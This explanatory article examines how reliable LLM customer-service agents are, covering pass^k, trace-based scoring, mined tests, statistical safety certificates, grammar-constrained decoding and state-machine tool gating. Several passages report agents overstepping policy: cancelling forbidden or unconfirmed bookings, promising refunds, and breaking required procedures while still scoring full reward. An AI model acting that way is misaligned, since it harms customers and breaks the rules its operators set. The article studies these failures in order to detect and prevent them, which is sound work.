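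In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy reservation made more than 24 hours ago without travel insurance. The policy forbids this, so a correct run leaves the database unchanged. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another run, the same model refused the cancellation and passed.

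An average over single attempts hides this kind of inconsistency. The τ-bench researchers therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

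Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%. Both attempts succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is about 54%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Another that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. The airline would much prefer the second agent, because it can find the tasks that fail and send those customers to a person.

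### Scores in late 2026

The best scores varied widely between domains. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, two models reached 99.1%, so the telecom tasks no longer distinguish between strong models. GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline ranking with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. The banking tasks are harder, and Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

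The airline score probably understates what models can do. GPT-5.1 is far from OpenAI's newest model, and the top 39 entries in the ranking are within five percentage points of each other, as one would expect if flawed tasks were limiting all their scores. The original airline tasks certainly had flaws, and a cleaned-up version, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the others had answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by requiring cancellations that it forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed those tasks.

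In the banking domain, an agent has to search 698 documents to find the relevant rules, and a task requires 9.5 tool calls on average. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the best model when the benchmark launched in March 2026 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If all tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its pass^4 would have been 0.374⁴, or about 2%. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, though it is inconsistent on many others.

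Newer models are inconsistent too, at least outside dialogue. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* runs each of 80 data-analysis tasks five times and counts a task as solved only if all five answers are correct. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 62.5%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which applies a stricter standard to 507 cases from business workflows. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes its aim as finding out whether an agent can succeed twenty times in a row. Repeated attempts are much better for exposing an unreliable agent than for certifying a reliable one, because by the zero-failure calculation, twenty successes on one task still allow a failure rate of up to 14% on that task.

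### Right outcome, wrong procedure

Suppose a simulated customer wants to cancel a flight reservation, and the airline's policy allows it. One agent asks for confirmation, gets a yes and cancels. Another cancels immediately. Both leave the database in the same state, so both get full scores, although the second broke the rule that agents must get confirmation first. A score based on the final database can reveal a missing confirmation only if the customer would have said no.

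*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured some of what this scoring misses by auditing 1,368 trials of τ²-bench's retail tasks. In 17 trials, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full reward. In three others, the agent changed an order's items before its address, although the rule requires changing the address first. All three received full reward because the final database is the same either way. These violations were rare, but the audit covered only two rules, and neither was about confirmation.

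*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect τ² reward and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). Across all 140 of the model's conversations, most violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which usually does no harm. The count also includes more serious lapses, such as skipping a required tool, which risks a wrong calculation. The 83% figure is good evidence that outcome scores miss violations, but it is a poor measure of how often those violations harm customers.

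For tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, the τ²-bench airline checker requires only that the database is unchanged. An agent that did nothing but transfer every customer to a person would pass all such tasks. The checker can also fail a correct answer, because it searches for exact text. In one task it searches for "23553", so an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails.

Scoring the trace as well as the final database would catch a missing confirmation. But somebody would then have to write the procedural rules precisely enough for a program or an LLM judge to apply them.

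### Mining a workflow graph through chat

A benchmark contains the situations its designers thought of, for an agent they built. AgentEval, Lin and colleagues' tool for reconstructing a graph from conversations, writes new tests for any agent a company connects it to. It needs only access to the chat window and a way to start a new session.

The tool first explores each agent, in most cases through 12 conversations of up to six turns each. The first conversation covers what the agent can do, the next two complete an ordinary request, and the fourth repeats an earlier request to check for consistency. For each later conversation, an LLM uses the transcripts so far to choose something they don't yet cover well.

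AgentEval then builds its graph of the agent's activities, in which differently worded versions of the same question share a node. From the transcripts and the graph, it writes up to 50 tests of each of two kinds:

- Functional tests replay a request that the agent completed during the exploration, and check that the outcome and any stated prices are the same.
- Boundary tests target points where the agent ought to check something before going on. The tool cycles through the nodes and has an LLM change one thing that the customer does near each of them, such as saying yes before the agent has asked for confirmation. If the node lies deep in a conversation, the test first replays the messages that lead there.

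A separate LLM judge reads each transcript and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. To evaluate the tool, Lin and colleagues ran it five times on each of the four text-based τ³-bench agents. Another LLM, with access to the agents' source code and databases, audited the tests and the verdicts. The table gives averages over the five runs. Coverage is the share of documented behaviours that the functional tests exercised, and the next two columns describe the boundary tests. The last column counts the functional and boundary tests in which a human check confirmed a real fault.

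| Agent | Coverage | Distinct boundaries tested | False-alarm rate | Confirmed faulty conversations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 95% | 46.0 | 3% | 2.4 |
| Retail | 95% | 42.6 | 4% | 2.4 |
| Telecom | 87% | 38.8 | 4% | 7.8 |
| Banking | 72% | 42.4 | 7% | 4.6 |

One of the faults is the one that the airline in the running example fears. A simulated customer asked to cancel a business-class round trip for two and gave a reason, then withdrew the request in the next message. By then the agent had cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The retail agent made a similar mistake with a $360.55 order and then told the customer that it couldn't undo the cancellation. Like a counterexample trace from a model checker, each transcript proves that the agent can break the rule.

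The graph contributes to this success, though sometimes only a little. When the researchers gave the test-writing LLM only a summary of the graph instead of cycling through its nodes, the tests covered between 2.0 and 7.0 fewer boundaries. When they gave it only the transcripts, the tests covered 9.6 fewer boundaries for the airline agent but only 0.6 fewer for the telecom agent.

The false-alarm rates are probably underestimates. The auditor accepted 81 failed boundary tests as real faults, but the researchers could confirm only 43 of them after comparing them with the policy and the tool calls. Lin and colleagues also deliberately damaged copies of the agents, and AgentEval detected 28 of 32 altered prompts but only 17 of 29 altered tools, averaged over five runs. Sometimes the agent worked around the altered tool by inferring the right value from the conversation. If a tool changes the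 amount of a refund but the agent's messages stay the same, the fault can't be detected from the chat alone.

### From nodes to statements

A node in the mined graph groups together many replies, so it may contain several unstated rules, and the LLM that writes the test has to guess which one to test and what the agent should do. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the nodes with statements that an LLM extracts from the agent's own replies. Each statement describes a single condition and what the agent does when it holds, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class".

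The tool writes some tests from a statement alone and others from a statement combined with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail. For the retail agent, 126 statements and 91 instructions make 11,466 pairs, and a run can try at most 400 of them. The tool gives priority to statements unlike those it has already used. It chooses instructions with a bandit algorithm, which balances repeating what has worked against trying alternatives.

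The researchers then made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, changing one passage of the policy in each copy. They ran three sets of tests on the copies. An LLM wrote the "direct" set after receiving the transcripts and a request for boundary tests, but no graph or statements.

| Tests from | Airline: tests written | Airline: faults found | Retail: tests written | Retail: faults found |
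|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| Direct | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it also had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better tests from that of more tests. On the original, undamaged agents in all four domains, AdaT²'s 1,176 tests exposed a confirmed fault 12 times and AgentEval's 350 tests did so six times. AgentEval, the older tool, did slightly better per test, although these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. AdaT²'s clearer advantage is that a larger share of its tests check behaviour the company specified (63–83%, depending on the domain, against 48–68% for AgentEval). AgentEval's tests more often checked for general good practice, such as asking for a missing value.

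All three sets missed the same four retail faults. One of these changed the reasons for which a customer may cancel an order.

### A mined graph and a designed one

Unlike the cancellation table, a mined graph or list of statements doesn't give the total number of cases to test, so a test suite can cover every node and still miss a path that the agent takes once in ten thousand conversations. The expected behaviour is also less reliable because it comes from the system under test. If the airline's agent wrongly told a customer during exploration that a fare was refundable, AgentEval may record that answer as correct and fail a later version that gets it right. AdaT² explicitly assumes that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. Turner avoided this problem in the dialogues for people with cognitive impairments by writing the tests separately from the diagrams.

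Testing a rule fully also requires both cases where its condition is met and cases where it isn't. A test in which the agent refuses an ineligible cancellation doesn't show that it accepts an eligible one, and an agent that refuses everybody would pass. AdaT²'s tests covered 75 of the airline agent's rules but included both kinds of case for only 13. Across the four domains, each tool tested both kinds for fewer than a quarter of the rules it covered. By comparison, the nine conversations that cover the cancellation table necessarily include both "eligible" and "ineligible", and both "yes" and "no".

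Mined tests are still very useful, especially for checking that an update hasn't broken something. But they are chosen to expose failures, so they aren't a random sample of what customers do. Even if all 300 pass, the airline can't put *n* = 300 into the zero-failure formula and conclude that fewer than 1% of its conversations will fail.

### Statistical certificates

Some researchers have tried to state formal confidence levels for an LLM's behaviour. *BEAVER* (2025) first computes firm bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt breaks a rule. It then draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, counts how many are risky, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share of risky prompts. The interval is an exact version of the 3/*n* rule that also works when some trials fail. For example, three failures in 1,000 independent trials give a 95% interval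 from 0.06% to 0.87%.

*BEAVER*'s distribution pairs ordinary requests with hostile system prompts from a prepared collection. In a test of whether models would reveal email addresses from a leaked set, the intervals for the five models overlapped, so the test could not show that any model leaked less than the others. The certificate is valid for that collection of prompts. An airline would need a certificate for its own customers' messages, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.

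Other certificates are narrower or rest on more assumptions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous bounds on the probability of a harmful answer, but only for one fixed prompt at a time. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of unsafe output under particular generation settings. A guardrail model labels which outputs are unsafe, so the bound depends on the accuracy of those labels.

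Safety is harder to assure for a whole conversation than for a single reply, because each turn is another chance to fail. If an analysis guarantees a safe reply with probability at least *p* at every turn, whatever happened before, then the probability that all *k* replies are safe is at least *pᵏ*. With *p* = 99%, this lower bound is 94% for six turns and 82% for twenty. With *p* = 90%, it is 53% for six turns and 12% for twenty.

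*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound. It groups conversation states into modes, which are regions of the model's internal representation of the text. It then bounds the probability of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes, and takes the worst route a conversation could follow. The resulting lower bound can be about twice the simple one, and in experiments six LLMs did better than their certified bounds. Even if the airline's simple bound of 12% doubled, the certificate would cover only about a quarter of its twenty-turn conversations.

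These certificates mostly concern harmful text. An agent can make a wrongful cancellation without producing any, so the airline would have to define its own notion of failure and sample its own conversations. The result would still apply only while customers kept behaving the same way. If a customer discovered a phrase that made the agent cancel non-refundable tickets and posted it online, the next week's conversations would come from a different distribution.

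## What does grammar-constrained decoding guarantee?

Grammar-constrained decoding restricts the model's output directly, so its guarantee, unlike a statistical certificate's, holds whatever customers write. The developer writes a grammar, a set of formal rules defining the allowed outputs, and the software blocks every token that can't lead to one of them. But the guarantee covers only what the grammar describes, usually the form of the output, so an agent can still produce a well-formed instruction to cancel the wrong reservation.

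### Masking the tokens

Suppose the airline keeps its table of states but has a model interpret the customer's answer at Confirm1. The model must return a line of JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The grammar allows three outputs:

- {"action": "cancel"}
- {"action": "keep"}
- {"action": "ask_again"}

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the general algorithm, which repeats the same steps for each token:

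1. A parser reads the output so far and works out its position in the grammar.
2. The parser checks every token in the vocabulary and marks those that could come next in a valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software draws the next token from the rescaled probabilities.

If *h* is the prompt plus the output so far, *A*(*h*) is the set of allowed tokens and *p* is the model's own distribution, the software draws an allowed token *a* with probability

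*q*(*a* | *h*) = *p*(*a* | *h*) / α(*h*)

Here α(*h*) is the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls this the feasible mass.

At Confirm1, every output begins with `{"action": "`, so the first token that can vary is the start of the value. If the customer has answered "yes please", the model might give "cancel" a probability of 60%, "refund" 30%, "ask" 3%, "keep" 2% and other tokens 5%. No allowed value begins with "refund" or any of the other tokens, so the software blocks them. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 65%, which is the feasible mass. After rescaling, "cancel" has 92%, "ask" 5% and "keep" 3%. If the software draws "ask", the grammar then forces "_again".

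Grammar-constrained decoding works with any model that generates one token at a time, but the software needs the model's next-token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's didn't provide them. Providers have since begun to block disallowed tokens on their own servers, so a company that rents a model can submit a schema describing the fields and types it wants.

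### Why every finished output is valid

Call an output completable if adding some tokens, or none, would make it valid. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens:

- The empty output is completable, provided that the grammar allows at least one output.
- If the output so far is completable, the mask allows at least one token. Every token it allows leaves the output completable, because that is the test for allowing it.
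- The mask allows the end-of-output marker only when the output is already valid.

So any output that ends with the marker is valid. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, the temperature or the customer's message, so it still holds if the customer tries to trick the agent. It also holds if the provider silently replaces the model, as long as the mask still matches the new model's vocabulary. At Confirm1 there are only three possible outputs, so an engineer can connect each one to an arrow in the table and test it.

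### Tokens, dead ends and length limits

The proof assumes that the mask is exactly right, which is hard to achieve because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. "Cancel" may be one token or two, and a single token may contain both the closing quotation mark and the bracket after it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the tokens "b" and "v", the parser hasn't yet received a complete operator, so its state is unchanged. The lexer, which tracks individual characters, narrows the possibilities to those three operators. A mask that ignored the lexer could block a legal token or admit one whose last character breaks the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up this check by comparing the model's whole vocabulary with the grammar's symbols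 in advance.

Decoding can also fail if the software keeps only the *k* most probable tokens before it applies the mask. If none of those tokens is valid, the mask removes them all and leaves nothing to sample.

A mask can also lead the model into a dead end, a partial output that has broken no rule so far but has no valid completion. Suppose the JSON includes a six-character reservation ID, and the mask checks only that each character is a letter or a digit. If the model writes five characters that no real ID begins with, there is no valid sixth. A parser for an ordinary grammar can rule out dead ends in advance, but this gets harder when distant parts of the output depend on each other. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) deals with models that translate sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning, where a reference such as "+2" requires the model to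 introduce at least two more concepts before the output can end.

Even an output that could be completed may be cut off before it is valid, because the software stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. Zhang set limits of 68 and 78 tokens, enough for roughly 90% and 95% of the reference answers. With ordinary masking, 6.5% of 1,132 outputs were invalid at the 68-token limit and 3.2% at the 78-token limit.

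Zhang's remedy keeps a complete valid ending in reserve. The software takes the model's preferred token if it can find a valid ending to follow it within the remaining length. Otherwise, it takes the next token of the reserved ending. By induction, if a valid ending fits at the start, one fits at every later step. All 1,132 outputs were valid under both limits, and their average accuracy under the tighter limit rose from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100.

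In the paper by Reddy and colleagues, four small models answered 500 mathematics problems under a mask, and only 90.8% to 98% of the outputs were valid, depending on the model. Length limits probably also explain the invalid outputs.

Length limits pose little risk at Confirm1, where a valid output takes perhaps ten tokens. A free-text field such as "reason" could run past the limit, but the airline can cap its length in the grammar. Truncation would also do little harm here, because the software can't read a truncated output and so cancels nothing.

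### How masking changes the model's choices

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the customer says "sure, I guess, if there's no fee". The model gives "cancel" a probability of 0.9 and "ask" a probability of 0.1. After "cancel", it would almost always continue with "_if_no_fee", which the grammar doesn't allow, so its probability of finishing validly is only 0.01. After "ask", that probability is 0.9.

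Letting the model generate without constraints and discarding every invalid output preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones. The model would write a valid "cancel" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid "ask_again" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. About 91% of the remaining outputs (0.09 / 0.099) would be "ask_again".

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid finish | Share if invalid outputs are discarded | Share under masking |
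|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% | 90% |
| ask | 0.1 | 0.9 | 91% | 10% |

Masking allows both first tokens, so the software picks "cancel" 90% of the time, or every time at temperature 0, and then blocks "_if_no_fee". This removes the customer's condition, and the airline cancels the reservation.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the exact rule for conditioning on validity. If *s*(*h*) is the probability that the model would finish validly from *h* without a mask, the correct probability of the next token *v* is

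*p*(*v* | *h*) × *s*(*hv*) / *s*(*h*)

Masking leaves out *s*. Reddy and colleagues derive the effect on a complete valid output *z* for a prompt *x*:

*q*(*z* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) / (α(*h*₁) × α(*h*₂) × … × α(*h*ₜ))

Correct conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, the total probability of all valid outputs, which is 0.099 here. Masking instead divides each output's probability by the product of the feasible masses along its path, which favours paths where the model put much of its probability on invalid continuations. That product is 0.01 for "cancel", so its probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.009 to 0.9. The probability of "ask_again" rises only from 0.09 to 0.1, because its product is 0.9.

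### Reducing the distortion

The airline can remove the distortion exactly because there are only three valid outputs. The software uses the model to compute the probability of each complete output, then divides each probability by their sum. Most grammars allow too many outputs for this, so researchers have looked for approximations.

Some methods sample repeatedly, record the dead ends and steer later samples away from them. This can be slow. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, one such method took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. Their alternative, SHIM, does most of its computation in advance. The model generates 1,000 outputs without a mask, and a small statistical model learns from them to estimate *s* from the grammar's state and the next token. During generation, the software multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this estimate. The mask still blocks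 the same tokens, so the validity proof still applies.

On 14 grammars for logical formulas, SHIM's output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking's, measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Its simpler versions were no slower than masking. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was still the best method for one.

*AdapTrack* (2025) instead backtracks, and is more likely to when a large share of the next options are invalid. Compared with masking, it improved accuracy by up to 361% on a synthetic test of unfamiliar programming interfaces, up to 39% on a real-world one, and up to about 8% and 6% on two general programming benchmarks. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs, so it can learn which early tokens lead to poor endings.

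Reddy and colleagues' method needs no training. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured answer under the mask with the draft in its context. Once the context contains the answer, the model gives valid tokens a higher probability, so the mask has less to change. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

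### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

Studies from 2024 reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format. Either the instruction to use the format or the mask that enforced it could have caused this. Reddy and colleagues separated the effects of the two on 500 harder mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | No format | Asked for JSON, no mask | Asked for JSON, mask | Free draft, then mask |
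|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and applying the decoding mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. Writing a draft first recovered much of the loss, but the second step mostly copies the draft, including its mistakes. In the four models for which the paper reports these figures, at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to right answers, while 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to wrong ones.

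Masks can also improve accuracy, particularly when most errors are in the output's form. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested models that fill in a text in several passes instead of writing from left to right. When one of them sampled tokens randomly instead of choosing the most probable ones, its accuracy on tool calls fell from 63.9% to 22.3%, largely because more outputs broke the format. Constrained decoding brought accuracy back to nearly its earlier level. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a constraint that suited the task helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

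The harm a strict format does to a model's output varies, and the distortion formula suggests that it depends largely on the feasible mass, the probability the model gives to valid tokens. If that is already 99% at each step, masking changes little. The strongest current models, which are much larger than any in the table, probably come close to this for a short JSON object. An airline with a weaker model could let it discuss the customer's answer in free text before it fills in the field.

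Having a model reason first doesn't always solve the problem, though. When Reddy and colleagues constrained only the final answer of a small reasoning model, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When they instead had a second model convert its draft answer to JSON, accuracy was 62.6%.

### Valid form, wrong content

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately. Five models, ranging from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each attempted 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt or calling functions. Chavan ran them without a mask and with two different masking programs. The table gives the results for one of the programs, XGrammar.

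| Model | Valid form, no mask | Valid form, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grammar-constrained decoding eliminated every structural failure. With 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's score by about seven percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text ("4.98") where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were correct, so their only error had been in the format.

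Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3 0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask, because the schema accepted a list containing a single call. Requiring two calls in the schema would force a second one, but it couldn't ensure that the call served the user's purpose. Under the mask, Llama 3.2 1B made both calls with all the required fields and got a perfect score for the task, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

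The perfect score also shows that the content scores are generous, because they measure whether a function call has the required fields but not whether the values make sense. For the airline, {"action": "cancel"} is valid after any customer message, including "no".

### Listing the approved replies

A grammar can list the airline's nine prewritten prompts. The model then can't send anything else, and the lawyers can again read every reply in advance. But the model still selects which prompt to send, so it might send the message that a reservation is cancelled when it isn't. The grammar allows this error because the message is on the list.

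The model's choice among the approved replies is least reliable when the customer says something unexpected, because the model then gives all of those replies a low probability. Suppose a customer asks whether travel insurance covers the loss. The model starts to write "Your insurance may cover this", and the mask allows "Your" because one approved reply is "Your reservation has been cancelled". The next allowed word is "reservation", so the customer gets an alarming reply that doesn't answer the question. The airline can reduce this risk by scoring the nine replies as complete texts, and by adding one that says the agent can't help with the question.

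A fixed list also can't include details such as dates and refunds. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (2022) solves this by building a new grammar for each turn from the data the dialogue system has just retrieved or computed. Handwritten rules determine which sentences may describe which data, and the language model picks a natural one. For example, a rule might produce "I found 2 event on Monday", which is true but ungrammatical, but the model will usually choose a better-formed alternative.

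If the rules describe the data faithfully, every reply the grammar allows is true, which is a much stronger guarantee than valid form. For example, the airline could write a rule that produces "Your reservation has been cancelled" only when the database records the cancellation. Someone would have to check the rules, but they are finite and written down. Even then, a true reply might not answer the customer's question.

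### Tool calls

Because a model writes its tool calls token by token, correct structure isn't guaranteed, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) notes. Constraining decoding with a grammar built from the tool descriptions does guarantee it, so the agent can name only tools that exist and must give every required argument in the right format. *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (2025) uses constrained decoding only where a model's output goes into a tool. This is sensible because a program needs a tool call in an exact format, while a customer can cope with unusual wording.

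A well-formed call to cancel_reservation may still be forbidden because the fare rules don't allow a cancellation or the customer hasn't confirmed it. The model may also have misunderstood what the customer wants. The software could limit the allowed IDs to the customer's own reservations, which would rule out invented ones, but the model can still cancel the wrong trip if the customer has two booked.

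Masking may make some errors more harmful. When a model without a mask calls cancel_reservation by mistake, the call is sometimes malformed, so it fails and changes nothing. Masking gives every call the right format, which makes the same mistake more likely to cancel the reservation. The airline could leave cancel_reservation out of the grammar until the customer says yes, but then the guarantee that the customer agreed comes from whatever tracks the conversation and selects the grammar.

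### Following a dialogue flow

A company policy often fixes the order of steps, such as finding a flight, confirming it and taking payment. In *FLAP*, Roy, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) tried to enforce such an order during decoding. Their model plans how to handle a request by writing a series of thoughts, each followed by a call to an API (here, a function in the company's software).

FLAP keeps one graph showing the order of steps in the company's workflow and another showing which calls need the results of earlier calls. For example, FindFlight takes airport codes, so it has to come after GetAirports. A step or call is permitted once everything it depends on has happened.

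A single token rarely reveals which call the model is heading for, so FLAP looks ahead. For each of the most probable next tokens, it has the model continue to the end of the next thought and call. It then computes a score *H*, which is higher if the thought matches a permitted step and the customer's request, and if the call is permitted and fits the thought. The final score of the token is

(1 − λ) × *P* + λ × *H*

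where *P* is the model's own probability and λ sets the weight of the rules. Roy and colleagues tested this on 260 requests in four domains, with 13 workflows and 64 API functions. The table shows errors as a percentage of each plan, averaged over the plans. Ranges cover four versions of FLAP.

| Model | Calls out of order, without FLAP | Calls out of order, with FLAP | Steps out of order, without FLAP | Steps out of order, with FLAP |
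|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 3.6–7.7% | 3.1% | 5.1–6.5% |
| MPT 7B | 29.6% | 1.3–2.1% | 11.9% | 4.3–6.3% |

With FLAP, Mistral made slightly more errors in the order of steps, probably because its plans became more complete. Without FLAP, it wrote an average of 4.8 calls per plan, while the correct plans needed 6.84, and a plan that leaves out calls has fewer chances to put steps in the wrong order.

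These are large improvements but not guarantees, because the constraint on order is soft. A forbidden call gets a lower score instead of a probability of zero, so the model can still make the call if it assigns it a high enough probability before the penalty. Roy and colleagues note that a weight of zero would make the constraint hard, but they left the weight adjustable because models differ in how often they invent calls.

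FLAP also writes the whole plan before the conversation continues, and assumes that the customer won't change their mind. It doesn't check the arguments of the calls. A plan can put Confirm before OrderTrip, but the customer hasn't answered yet when the plan is written. To enforce the airline's explicit-yes rule, the software has to check the answer when it arrives.

*FlowAgent* (2025) distinguishes systems that put the workflow in a prompt from those in which an ordinary program moves between dialogue states and the model works inside one state at a time. *Stateful CARS* (2026) is closer to constrained decoding, but it constrains an agent's complete run. A separate program checks which runs comply with a policy, and the method preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to the compliant runs, which step-by-step masking doesn't do. The method is easier to use in a simulation than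 with a live customer, because an agent can't discard a run and start again once the customer has read its messages.

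## What is recovered by placing the model inside a state machine?

The airline can keep its old table and use the model only for particular jobs inside it, such as classifying what the customer wrote, wording the replies, or choosing which tool to call. Each job the model takes over makes the service more flexible but removes some of the old guarantees.

### Classifying, wording and choosing

If the model only maps the customer's free-form message to an input class, such as "yes" or "not understood", the table still determines the next state and supplies a prewritten reply. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this type from Rasa, which sells software for building chatbots. An LLM translates the conversation into a small command language, and ordinary code executes the business logic. In Rasa's current product,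 a command can start, stop or resume a flow, which is a business process that a developer has written out step by step.

Everything after the classifier is unchanged, so an engineer can again run all 25 conversations, and the lawyers can again read all nine prompts. The classifier can also interpret far more than the old grammars could, because its input includes the whole conversation. In Rasa's example, a customer replies "cancel", which the system interprets as a request to cancel a card but might interpret differently in another context.

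The airline could also let the model word the replies. Rasa offers an optional rephraser, an LLM that adapts a prewritten message to the conversation. Rasa says it preserves the message's meaning and facts, but nothing proves that it always does. Rasa's *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* acknowledges that traditional end-to-end tests aren't sufficient for the rephraser, and suggests manual checks or an LLM judge. Developers can switch it on for specific messages only, so the airline could use it to soften the news that a fare is ineligible and leave the confirmation question exactly as written.

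CLARITY, the medical triage assistant of Shaposhnikov and colleagues, gives the model more freedom. Its state machine has six states, including information collection, emergency and free dialogue. An LLM writes the questions, suggests possible diagnoses and explains each referral. The system handled 55,856 dialogues in its second pilot study. The researchers measured how often it chose the right specialist (its first recommendation had a precision of 77%), but they did not check whether its explanations were true. The state machine controls which kind of message a patient receives next, but it does not prevent the explanation in that message from being wrong.

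Finally, the model could choose its own actions from the tools that the current state permits, which is called tool gating. The table below shows which guarantees return as the model takes on each job in turn.

| Guarantee | Model classifies | Model also words replies | Model also chooses permitted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies readable in advance | Returns | Lost | Lost |
| Specified response to every input class | Returns | Next step only | List of permitted tools only |
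| Coverage with a known denominator | Returns for transitions | Returns for transitions | Returns for transitions, not for the model's choices |
| Same output for the same input | Returns for the same classes | Next step only | Lost |
| Steps in a fixed order | Returns | Returns if key questions stay prewritten | Returns if key questions stay prewritten |
| Certain end | Returns | Returns | Returns with a limit on turns and tool calls |
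| Local effects of edits | Returns, except for edits to the classifier | Lost for wording | Returns only for the permitted order of steps |

### A rule that holds whatever the model does

It may seem odd that the order of steps can be guaranteed when an unpredictable model chooses them. To see why, suppose the airline lets the model run the conversation but gives it only these tools:

| State | Tools the model can call | What changes the state |
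|---|---|---|
| Start | find_reservation, transfer | found → Found; not found → Start |
| Found | check_fare_rules, transfer | eligible → Eligible; ineligible → Unchanged |
| Eligible | ask_to_confirm, keep, transfer | ask_to_confirm → Asked; keep → Unchanged |
| Asked | none | customer says yes → Confirmed; any other answer → Eligible |
| Confirmed | cancel, transfer | cancel → Cancelled; a new message from the customer → Eligible |

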